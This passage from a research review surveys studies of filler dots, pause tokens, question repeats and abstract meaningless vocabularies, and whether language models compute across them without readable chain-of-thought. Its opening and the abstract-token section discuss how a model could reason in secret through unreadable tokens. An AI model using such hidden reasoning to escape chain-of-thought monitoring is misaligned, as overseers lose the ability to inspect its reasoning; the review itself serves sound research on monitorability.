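What counts as interpretable matters more. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that produces text by revising many tokens over repeated passes. The model's bound is 23,571 if the states between passes count as interpretable and 608,016 if they do not.

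Sheffield and colleagues' measure counts written tokens as interpretable even if the CoT becomes garbled during training, because they want a figure that developers can calculate before training begins. But a model that used unreadable tokens to carry results could reason in secret through a chain much longer than its measured depth. Each token would carry much less information than a hidden state. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, a token picked from the vocabulary of 262,144 holds at most 18 bits, while a hidden state of 1,152 16-bit numbers holds 18,432. However, Li and colleagues' circuit proof needs only one bit per token.

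### Moving written steps into the layers

Training can sometimes remove a model's CoT without losing the ability that came with it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a version of parity. The model sees n bits and must say whether the number of 1s among k of them is odd, without being told which k. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki had earlier proved that gradient-based training on only questions and answers, with slightly imprecise gradients, can't do meaningfully better than guessing on this task unless the number of examples or updates grows faster than polynomially.

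Intermediate results make the problem learnable. With 16 secret bits, the CoT gives the parity of 8 pairs, then of 4 groups of four, then of 2 groups of eight, and finally of all 16, for 15 results on four levels. Huang and colleagues first train the model with all of these visible. They then replace the lowest level with zeros, train again, and continue upwards until only the final answer remains as a target. They prove that a model with log₂ k layers learns the parity of k secret bits this way from a polynomial number of examples and then answers in one forward pass.

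The blanks stay in the input after training, and the model computes the missing intermediate results at those positions. In a test with 30 bits, 16 of them secret, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy. At each blank position, attention concentrated on the two earlier results the model had to combine there.

The result is consistent with the limit on depth. Fifteen written steps fit into four layers because the steps on each level don't depend on one another. If each step depended on the one before, the 15 steps would not fit in the same way. Huang and colleagues also helped their simplified transformer a good deal by fixing in advance which layer handles which level, restricting attention to match, and rounding the weights to whole numbers after every update. Their theorem shows that a model can learn to internalise a CoT, but not that ordinary training teaches a large language model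 to do so.

### Solutions that training does not find

All the theorems on blank and written tokens concern expressive power, which means that some setting of the weights solves the problem. Training may never reach that setting. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), four-layer transformers had to track the state of a simple machine through 15, 20 or 25 steps. Training on the answers alone failed, but training with a CoT succeeded. Gradually removing the CoT during training also succeeded, in some cases even with a single layer, apparently because the model spread the intermediate states across its width. Such models could therefore represent a solution that training on the answers alone did not find. A shallow model can do this because the sequences are short, while the theorems concern sequences of any length. The models that internalised their CoT did much worse out of distribution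 than those that still wrote it out.

London and Kanade ran into the same difficulty with blank filler tokens. They trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of up to 300 bits. When trained only on the final answer, no model did better than chance at any length, with or without filler. The models with filler learned the task once they were also trained to predict useful intermediate counts at the filler positions. Models without filler received intermediate labels too, but their accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits.

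Theorems about expressive power don't identify the cause of a particular gain either. Claude Opus 4.5 may have used Greenblatt's dots for parallel work, but the theorems would still hold if it had only responded to the accompanying instruction. The cause of a failure can be just as unclear. Li and colleagues attribute LaMDA's poor results with dots to the need for serial steps, which dots can't provide. But LaMDA may never have learned to use dots for computation, in which case it would also fail on problems that parallel work could solve.

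## Models trained to use meaningless tokens

The theorems don't settle what models will learn in training, so several groups have trained models on sequences that contain meaningless tokens. These experiments can show that a model can learn to compute across such tokens, and what training it needs to do so. Ordinary training data contains nothing like these sequences, so the experiments can't establish that ordinary language models do the same.

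### Dots in place of sums

Pfau and colleagues used a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of items, each made up of a few digits. The model must say whether any three items add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here is an example with four items of two digits:

A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13

The first digits of B, C and D add up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, and the second digits add up to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Both sums end in 0, so the answer is "true". No other three items work.

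A transformer with enough spare positions can solve this in a few layers. In one layer, each spare position adds a different pair of items, and in the next it looks for a third item that completes the sum. The position that produces the answer then checks whether any spare position found one.

Pfau and colleagues trained a Llama model with 4 layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on ten million puzzles with three-digit items. When the list had six items, the model learned the puzzle with or without dots. When it had twelve, the model got 66% right if it had to answer immediately, which they regard as close to chance. It got 100% right with either dots before the answer or a written chain of thought that listed the sums of pairs. The model without dots went through its training data 25 times instead of 5, so its failure probably wasn't due to too little training.

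Dots helped only when the puzzle was too hard for the model to solve in a single pass. With eight items, they helped only when each item had at least six digits. Pfau and colleagues therefore expected integer addition to be too simple for large models to benefit from dots.

They also tested a case in which the model receives the information it needs only at the end of the input, as when a question follows a long document. The model had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but a random shift disguised the digits. Only the last input token identified the shift, so the model could not use it at the earlier positions, which held the numbers. In the best of five runs, the model scored 78.7% when it answered immediately, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a written CoT. The filler was a copy of the disguised numbers with dots in between, so it varied with the problem, unlike a plain row of dots,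 but added no new information.

### The training that made dots useful

In the main 3SUM experiments, half of the training sequences had dots before the answer and half had a written CoT. For the four-item example, the CoT is "AB 70 AC 27 AD 18 BC 97 BD 88 CD B". Each pair of letters is followed by its sum, except the last pair, CD, which is followed by B, the item that completes the triple with C and D.

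When Pfau and colleagues removed the written CoT and trained only on dots, with fourteen items, the model stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. A dot is nearly always followed by another dot, so the dots in the training data don't show the model what to compute there. It can learn that only from the final "true" or "false".

The written sums provide the missing guidance because each sum depends only on the question. The model learns to add a particular pair at a particular position, and it can do the same addition when that position holds a dot.

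Pfau and colleagues also tried a CoT that solves the same puzzle serially. It lists only triples whose first digits add up to zero, then checks their remaining digits. If A were 15 instead of 05, the CoT would begin with A, B and C, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, and reject them because 5 + 5 + 2 = 12. It would then move on to B, C and D. What the model writes next depends on what it found earlier, so a fixed row of dots can't reproduce the procedure.

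Models trained on a mixture of this serial CoT and dots failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. The model in the other run scored above 95% on lists of ten items, but it still scored 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them. The puzzle could be solved in parallel, but the models failed because nothing in their training showed them how to solve it that way.

### What the frozen layers contained

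A model could also score well with dots for reasons unrelated to computation at the dots. To test this, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on fourteen items with 184 dots and froze everything except its last attention layer. They then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots, separately for each number of dots. Because the earlier layers were frozen, the retrained layer could only use the hidden states they produced.

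Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the full set. That fits the pairwise method, because fourteen items form 91 pairs, about half the full number of dots.

The retrained layer might have solved the puzzle itself, so the researchers repeated the test on an easier version with ten one-digit items, which a model can solve without dots. On this version, the retrained layer reached 100% accuracy with 2% of the dots. More dots therefore help only when the puzzle is hard enough to need them. The test is good evidence that the dots' hidden states held results relevant to the answer, although it doesn't identify which sum each dot computed.

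### Pauses from pretraining onwards

3SUM is an artificial puzzle, and the training included the intermediate results. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried a more general approach in *Think before you speak*. They added a "pause" token to the vocabulary and let training determine its embedding, the list of numbers that enters the bottom layer. During pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, they inserted pauses at random positions, making up 10% of each sequence. They did not train the model to predict the pauses. When they fine-tuned the model on a task and when they tested it, they placed 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer.

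They trained models of 1 billion and 130 million parameters with pauses in one training stage, both or neither. The table shows the larger model's percentage scores with whichever number of pauses worked better.

| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
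| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (recalling facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of nine tasks. The gain on GSM8K was about as large as the variation between runs, but the gain on SQuAD was far larger. Goyal and colleagues suggest that more positions let the model spread its attention more finely over the passage. The smaller model improved on six tasks, but not on SQuAD. The researchers had expected smaller models to need the extra positions more, and conjecture that such models lack the capacity to use them.

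Pauses added only at fine-tuning gave small gains on some tasks and losses on others. Giving ordinary dots to a model that had never trained with pauses didn't help. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick answers, and that fine-tuning can't easily undo this.

Pauses placed before the question also helped the model trained with them in both stages. It scored 44.0% on SQuAD, compared with 36.4% without pauses and 55.9% with pauses after the question. This result is consistent with the pauses providing extra computation, because on these tasks the model could attend to the whole question even from the pauses before it, whereas a position normally can't use information from later ones.

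Later work made pauses useful without pretraining on them. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with three pauses after every token. The model solved 53.2% of GSM8K problems, against 47.6% for one fine-tuned without pauses. The score rose to 53.9% when the model could either continue or pause again after each token.

They attribute the difference from the earlier result to inserting pauses regularly instead of rarely and at random, and to changing how the model represents a pause's identity and position. Their fine-tuning also began with general web text and then moved to word problems, so it was closer to additional pretraining than Goyal and colleagues' fine-tuning on one task was. The model still wrote out its CoT, and the pauses gave it more computation for choosing each written token.

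### Gains that don't need pauses at the end

Training with pauses may help by reducing how much a model forgets during fine-tuning, a benefit unrelated to computation at answer time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*. They trained a small transformer on one set of number sequences and then on another. With a pause after every number, the model learned the second set as well as it did without pauses, but its prediction error on the first set rose to only about a quarter of the level reached without them.

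They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and on code, with the same number of pauses in different places. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model averaged 51.4% on the mathematics tests and 65.2% on the code tests. Pauses between the question and the response lowered the mathematics score to 50.5% but raised the code score to 66.6%. Pauses between the steps of the solution raised both, to 53.9% and 67.7%. Pauses at random positions lowered the mathematics score to 49.7%, so adding pauses was not enough by itself.

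Their reinforcement learning experiment distinguishes better between the two explanations. The model wrote its solutions without pauses, and pauses appeared only when the training procedure calculated weight updates. The average math score still rose by 1.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 0.4 for a 4-billion-parameter model. These gains are small, but extra computation at answer time can't explain them.

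This is closest to a distributional effect, since the pauses change what the model retains from its training. It probably accounts for little of the 20-point gain on SQuAD. The effect Kim and colleagues describe comes from fine-tuning, and when Goyal and colleagues added pauses only at that stage, the SQuAD score rose by less than 4 points.

### A vocabulary without human meaning

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) introduces Abstract Chain-of-Thought, in which the model chooses among 64 new tokens that have no meaning at the start, whereas every pause or dot is a fixed token. The model writes up to 128 of these new tokens, and nothing else, before responding in ordinary language.

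The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn to use them. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives a question, a full written solution, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the written solution, but the answer can't. Anything the answer takes from the solution must therefore pass through the hidden states at the abstract tokens.
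2. The researchers remove the written solution. The model now generates abstract tokens from the question alone, and trains on them together with the correct answer.
3. After three rounds of both procedures, reinforcement learning rewards abstract sequences that lead to good responses, as scored by another language model.

The abstract sequences are random in the first round, and the model generates them in later rounds. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The average token counts include both the reasoning and the response.

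| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.4 | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 |
| Abstract tokens, no reinforcement learning | 88.0 | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, all stages | 90.8 | 144 |
| Written CoT, with reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 |

The full method came within 2 points of written CoT with less than a tenth of the tokens. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts, it scored 58.8 with 171 tokens, while written CoT scored 58.1 with 735. Reinforcement learning alone did not produce a useful vocabulary.

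The reduction in tokens is smaller on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model with abstract tokens scored 24.4% using an average of 3,438 tokens, while the model with written CoT scored 25.6% using 9,343. At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens were abstract and the rest were ordinary text, so the abstract tokens had not replaced written working.

The model trained with pause tokens scored lower than the model without further training, but that model wrote more than a thousand tokens per problem, so the comparison doesn't show that pauses are worse than answering immediately. A more informative comparison is with abstract tokens, which did much better than pauses at a similar length, although the training for abstract tokens also drew on written solutions.

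Ramji and colleagues also varied the size of the vocabulary. With a single abstract token, traces can differ only in length. Scores generally rose as the vocabulary grew to 64 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. Shuffling the abstract tokens before the model responded lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, and shuffling the steps of a written CoT lowered it from 92.6% to 81.6%. Part of each loss may come from the unfamiliar sequence, but the vocabulary and shuffling results together suggest that the model used both the choice of tokens and their order.

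The model chooses each abstract token itself, so these tokens can carry results forward and add serial depth, as an ordinary CoT does, even though a reader sees only arbitrary labels. A token from a vocabulary of 64 can hold up to 6 bits, so a full trace of 128 tokens can hold up to 768 bits. The hidden states at those positions can hold far more, and the experiments don't separate their contribution from that of the tokens. The success of abstract tokens is evidence that a CoT can work without being readable, but it is little evidence of how much a model could do with filler such as a row of dots, which the model doesn't choose.

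### Rewards and imitation fell short

Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-235B, which gains from filler only in some settings, to use filler without any intermediate results. They trained it to multiply four-digit numbers and solve multi-step arithmetic problems. The model wrote its own filler, either choosing from 17 suggested kinds or inventing its own, and received a reward only if its final answer was correct.

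The model quickly developed strong preferences among filler tokens. On multiplication, it settled after about 30 training steps on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO spelling alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie). On arithmetic, its preferences were still changing late in training. NATO words had helped before the multiplication training, but afterwards they lowered the model's accuracy by 1.7 points. A preference that emerges under reinforcement learning is therefore not good evidence that the preferred filler is useful.

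With no worked examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy at multiplication rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, but this was measured without filler. In a test on 10,000 problems after training, it scored 73.62% when the experimenters supplied random numbers as filler and 73.19% without filler, a difference well within chance. It scored 73.30% when it wrote the random numbers itself. Counting and dots did slightly better in a comparison of different fillers, with gains of 2.0 and 1.7 points, so the large test doesn't rule out a small benefit from fillers other than random numbers.

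Training a model to imitate one that benefits from filler also failed. Baherwani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on filler responses from Claude Opus 4.5. They varied the filler (counting or dots), the training target (the whole response or only the answer), and the problems (all of them or only those Claude had solved). Qwen's arithmetic improved each time, but it did equally well without the filler. Claude's filler is the same for every problem, so it contains no information about what Claude computed at those positions.

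These failures are consistent with the 3SUM result, in which a model did not learn to use dots from the final answer alone. Written pair sums showed the 3SUM model what to compute, and written solutions served the same purpose in training with abstract tokens. Goyal and colleagues' models had no such guidance, but they were trained with pauses throughout pretraining, on 200 billion tokens.

Ordinary language models get neither kind of training on purpose. Pfau and colleagues argued that such models would learn to use filler only if ordinary text contained enough reasoning that can run in parallel, and they left open whether it does. But Brauer and colleagues found that open models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 perform better with filler without special training, so some models must acquire the ability in a way these experiments don't show.

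## Filler tokens given to deployed models

The first systematic test of filler in a chat model, reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found no benefit. It examined whether CoT helps through its content or only by giving the model more tokens to compute on. The researchers replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model with strings of "..." tokens, ranging in length from zero to the longest CoT the model had written in 100 attempts at the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks. It fell slightly on some, perhaps because the training data contained few such strings.

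This null result is less informative than it seems, because written reasoning also did little for the model on most of these tasks. Written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but added less than 5 points on six other tasks and lowered accuracy on the eighth. Filler had much room to help only on AQuA, where it did not improve accuracy.

Other tests in 2023 found no benefit from filler for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. GPT-4 scored about 10 points higher on GSM8K with it, but showed little or no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks.

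### Newer models that gain

Two years later, Greenblatt tested a wider range of models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. He needed problems the models had not memorised. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90% of the problems in several well-known competition sets without CoT, and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which suggests it was recalling answers. He therefore assembled 907 fairly easy problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and little-known Hungarian ones, and generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

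Most prompts contained ten demonstrations and told the model to reply with only a number. The problem was followed by either filler or more copies of the problem. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300 for competition problems and from 1 to 100 for arithmetic. In the repeat condition, competition problems appeared five times and arithmetic problems ten times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models.

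| Model | Competition: problem only | With filler | With repeats | Arithmetic: problem only | With filler | With repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
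| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

The gains from filler for the Opus models and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far too large to be due to chance. The small gains for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.2 on competition problems are weaker evidence, because each is barely statistically significant and chance could produce one such result among the 17 models Greenblatt tested with filler. None of the OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 gained from filler, and neither did Anthropic's small Haiku models.

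Open models can gain much more on other tasks. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and the later Kimi K2.5 four kinds of problem that each have a definite intermediate result:

- **One fact plus a number:** the age at which Mozart died plus 93.
- **Two facts:** the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.
- **A letter of a name:** the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
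- **A system of equations:** if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? (Here da is 81, so the answer is 164. The prompt also defines variables that don't matter.)

The table gives accuracy without and with filler. Kimi K2's results are for an easier version of the equations, because the standard version was too hard for it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | – | – |
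| Two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter of a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Filler nearly doubled the first two models' accuracy on the equations. On sums of two facts, a counting filler corrected DeepSeek V3's answers to 135 of 1,500 questions, but the net gain was small, so the filler must also have turned many right answers wrong. Filler raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, from 43% to 47% on the letter task but did not improve it on addition.

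### Is the filler only a cue?

In response to a reader, Greenblatt tested whether the gain came from his prompt, which told the model that the filler gave it extra space to process the problem. He used Opus 4.5, which had scored 45.2% on the competition problems without filler.

- With filler and the usual explanation, it scored 51.1%.
- With filler and no explanation, it scored 50.4%.
- With filler described as "distractor tokens", it scored 51.1%.
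- With the explanation but no filler, it scored 45.8%.

The instruction therefore explains almost none of the gain in this model. Baherwani and colleagues got the same result when they started Opus 4.5's reply with the word "pause" repeated many times. The model solved 80.7% of four-digit multiplications when the prompt mentioned the filler and 80.8% when it did not, compared with 71.8% without filler.

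Filler placed before the question could act as a cue, but the model could not use it to compute the answer. When Baherwani and colleagues moved the pauses in front of the question, accuracy on multiplication was 73.4%, and the difference from the score without filler could be due to chance. Accuracy on arithmetic was slightly lower than without filler. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler before the question on any of their tasks. Both results fit the extra-computation explanation.

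Even a cue might work only when it comes just before the answer. In at least one case, the gain seems to come from something other than computation on the question. Qwen3-235B, given no demonstrations, gained from a counting filler even when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 gain more, and more consistently, so Qwen's small gain may have a different cause.

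### Repeating the question

Repeats helped more of Greenblatt's models than filler did. Qwen3-235B gained 4 points from repeats on competition problems and about 1 from filler, and GPT-5.2 gained 8 points from repeats on arithmetic and about 1 from filler. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which went from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats. (Greenblatt had no filler results for it.)

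A second copy of a question isn't filler in the strict sense, because it contains information about the problem. In the first copy, the model processes the early tokens without access to the later ones. In the second, every token can draw on the whole of the first copy. Repeats therefore provide extra positions, as dots do, and also let the model process the beginning of the question with access to the end. A model that can't organise a computation across a row of numbers may still benefit from this access, which would explain why weaker models gain from repeats before they gain from filler.

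Repeats and filler gave nearly the same result for the strongest models. Greenblatt thinks models become able to use repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of capability, while their ability to use filler grows more gradually and levels off at the same gain.

Repeating the question can also partly replace demonstrations. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to add two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died. Without demonstrations, the model was right 64.7% of the time when the prompt contained the question once and 84.7% when it contained the question five times. Adding ten demonstrations to the five copies raised accuracy only to 85.7%. Greenblatt doesn't know why repeats can replace demonstrations. Part of the gain may be a form of priming, in which repeats help the model identify what kind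 of answer the prompt calls for.

### Which filler, and how much

For Opus 4.5, the choice of filler mattered little on competition problems. Counting to 300 and 300 words of lorem ipsum both gave 51%, and repeated dots gave 50%. Other models and tasks are more sensitive. When DeepSeek V3 had to add a number to a numerical fact, dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally, but numbers or letters in scrambled order gave scores about 10 points lower. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the content of the filler doesn't matter as long as the sequence isn't disruptive.

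Baherwani and colleagues tested filler most thoroughly, using 17 kinds that included prime numbers, animal names, US states and random strings. Nearly all of them improved Opus 4.5's accuracy, and none lowered it. Random strings helped on arithmetic problems but not on multiplication problems.

With Qwen3-235B, the ranking of the fillers depended on how many demonstrations the prompt contained. Without any, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered the model's accuracy at multiplication. With five or ten, each with the same filler between question and answer, the fillers that had been most harmful without demonstrations gave the best results, and those that had helped most tended to lower accuracy. With 100 filler tokens, the average effect of the 17 kinds of filler was under one point both without demonstrations and with ten, but the standard deviation between kinds was 5.2 points without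 demonstrations and 1.2 with ten.

Demonstrations probably reduce this variation by showing the model that filler is expected and that a bare number follows it. Without them, the model has no example of how to treat a string of random numbers and may confuse it with the numbers in the problem. This would explain why the harmful fillers stop doing harm, but not why they become the best ones.

Gains from filler usually rise with its length and then level off, and very long filler can lower scores. On competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 30.2% without filler to 35.6% when Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, but only to 32.6% when he used the numbers up to 3,000. GPT-4.1, which never gained from filler on arithmetic, dropped from 15.8% to 11.0% with the numbers up to 1,000. A study that tests only one length can therefore miss a gain or exaggerate the harm.

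### Gains and losses that come from the measurement

Baherwani and colleagues also tested the counting filler on 13 models, with ten demonstrations and 1,000 problems per task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. With samples of this size, a change of two or three points may be due to chance.

| Model | Arithmetic: no filler | With filler | Multiplication: no filler | With filler |
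|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
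| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is the largest in the table and the least trustworthy. The asterisks mark models for which Baherwani and colleagues could not write the start of the reply. They had to ask these models to produce the filler, but the models often wrote out their reasoning instead, and the researchers discarded those replies. Models are more likely to write out their reasoning on hard problems, so the remaining replies come mostly from easy ones. Opus 4.6 did so in about 90% of its arithmetic replies, so its score of 91.7% is based on roughly a tenth of the problems.

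About half of Opus 4.5's apparent gain from filler came from dropping hard problems. The model scored 45.8% without filler. When it wrote its own filler, it disobeyed in about 61% of replies and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the researchers supplied the filler and the word "Answer:", it almost never wrote out its reasoning, and it scored 57.0%, a gain of 11.2 points.

The same problem could affect Brauer and colleagues' results for filler that Kimi K2.5 wrote itself. The model complied in 71% of attempts, and on those its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and to 45.8% with counting. But accuracy with supplied filler was about as high, at 46%, so selection probably didn't create the gain.

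Filler can also appear to destroy an ability that the model still has. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines with ten demonstrations, it solved 90.6% of multiplications without filler. With the names of animals, fruits or colours as filler, it solved almost none. It wrote very long replies instead of short answers, so the low score reflects a broken format and not worse arithmetic. Through a commercial service, the same model scored 99.3% on the same problems without filler. The way the model was served caused this difference of almost 9 points, which is larger than most of the filler gains in the table.

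A broken format may also explain Greenblatt's oddest result, in which Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler but rose to 68.3% with repeats. Users can't switch off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt's method for testing it without CoT counts any reply that contains reasoning as wrong. If the filler led the model to reason more often, its score would fall even if its ability stayed the same.

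### Problems whose steps depend on each other

Filler helped a great deal with the systems of equations, even though their steps depend on each other and dots add almost no serial depth. Greenblatt's later study found the same with chains of facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can identify element 86, radon.

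Adding a count to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on questions with two such steps and from 18% to 34% on questions with three. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-step questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-step questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. One harder question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

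These results are consistent with the limit on serial depth, because recalling two or three facts need not use all of a large model's layers. Greenblatt's test with lookup tables supports this. He put every fact that might be needed into the prompt, so Opus 4.5 only had to match entries from one table to the next. With repeats, the model answered all two-step and three-step questions correctly, and more than three quarters of the four-step ones. Repeats, like filler tokens, add no depth, so the model had enough layers for four steps. Without the tables, the difficulty is probably in recalling the first fact in an early enough layer to use it for the second.

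Extra positions could help by letting the model look for the first fact in parallel, which gives the fact more chances to appear in a low layer, where later positions can still build on it. Consistent with this, Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results in the hidden states at the filler positions.

Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated Gemini's results. He limited the model's output to 20 tokens, and its failure on four-step problems suggests that it wasn't using hidden reasoning. This concern doesn't apply to Opus 4, whose score on two-step problems nearly doubled.

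### Small models and the opposite trend

Greenblatt's weakest models gained nothing from filler, but SmolLM2, the smallest model tested in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025), gained up to 12.4 points. The study tested models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU (general knowledge and academic subjects) and ARC (school science). It used six kinds of filler, including spaces, line breaks and full stops, and no demonstrations. Adding 64 spaces before the answer raised SmolLM2's ARC score from 42.7% to 53.0%.

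With spaces as filler, the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, improved at most from 95.2% to 95.4% on ARC, a difference of two questions out of 1,172, and by a quarter of a point on MMLU. Jang and colleagues conclude that small models use the extra positions to make up for their limited capacity. Among the models in between, however, the gains don't closely follow model size. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters did worse on MMLU with any number of spaces, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion gained up to 2.5 points.

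A cue could also explain SmolLM2's gain. The researchers took whichever answer letter the model gave the highest probability, and a weak model without demonstrations may favour certain letters regardless of the question. Filler could reduce that bias without helping the model work out the answer. They also compared filler just before and just after the word "Answer:", but both positions come after the question, so the comparison can't separate computation from a cue the way filler before the question can.

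Very long filler sharply reduced the larger models' performance. Qwen2.5-32B's MMLU score fell to 45.9% with 2,048 spaces and to 17.2% with 8,192, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

Jang and colleagues also examined when the benefit appears, using versions of the open model OLMo 2 saved during its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered the model's score on ARC. The score with filler reached and slightly exceeded the score without it only near the end of pretraining. During later instruction training, filler added about 1 point at every saved version. This is some evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to use filler, which Goyal and colleagues' results with dots that models had not been trained to use gave no reason to expect. But 1 point is only about a dozen questions, and successive versions of one model are not independent tests.

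### How general the effect is

The studies' results differ partly because they used different tasks. With filler, DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on Brauer and colleagues' systems of equations and 3 points on their sums of two facts, but showed no reliable gain on Greenblatt's arithmetic. Its successor, V3.2, gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic. Testing only one of these tasks could have suggested that this family of models benefits greatly from filler or not at all.

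The effect of filler is hard to see when a model's score is already close to 0 or 100%. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems without filler, so it could hardly improve. Qwen3-235B solved only 11%, so the problems may have been too hard for any amount of parallel work to solve. On the easier task of counting the variables in a piece of code, all 17 fillers helped Qwen3-235B. But GLM-5 and GPT-5.2 started at 42% and 33% on multiplication, which left room for their scores to rise or fall, and neither improved with filler.

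Filler also affects models differently even when their starting scores are similar. Without filler, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus 4.5 all solved between 69% and 72% of the multiplications. With the same counting filler, their scores changed by −0.4, +7.3 and +10.0 points, respectively. The models differ in size, training data and later training, so Baherwani and colleagues' data can't show which of these is responsible.

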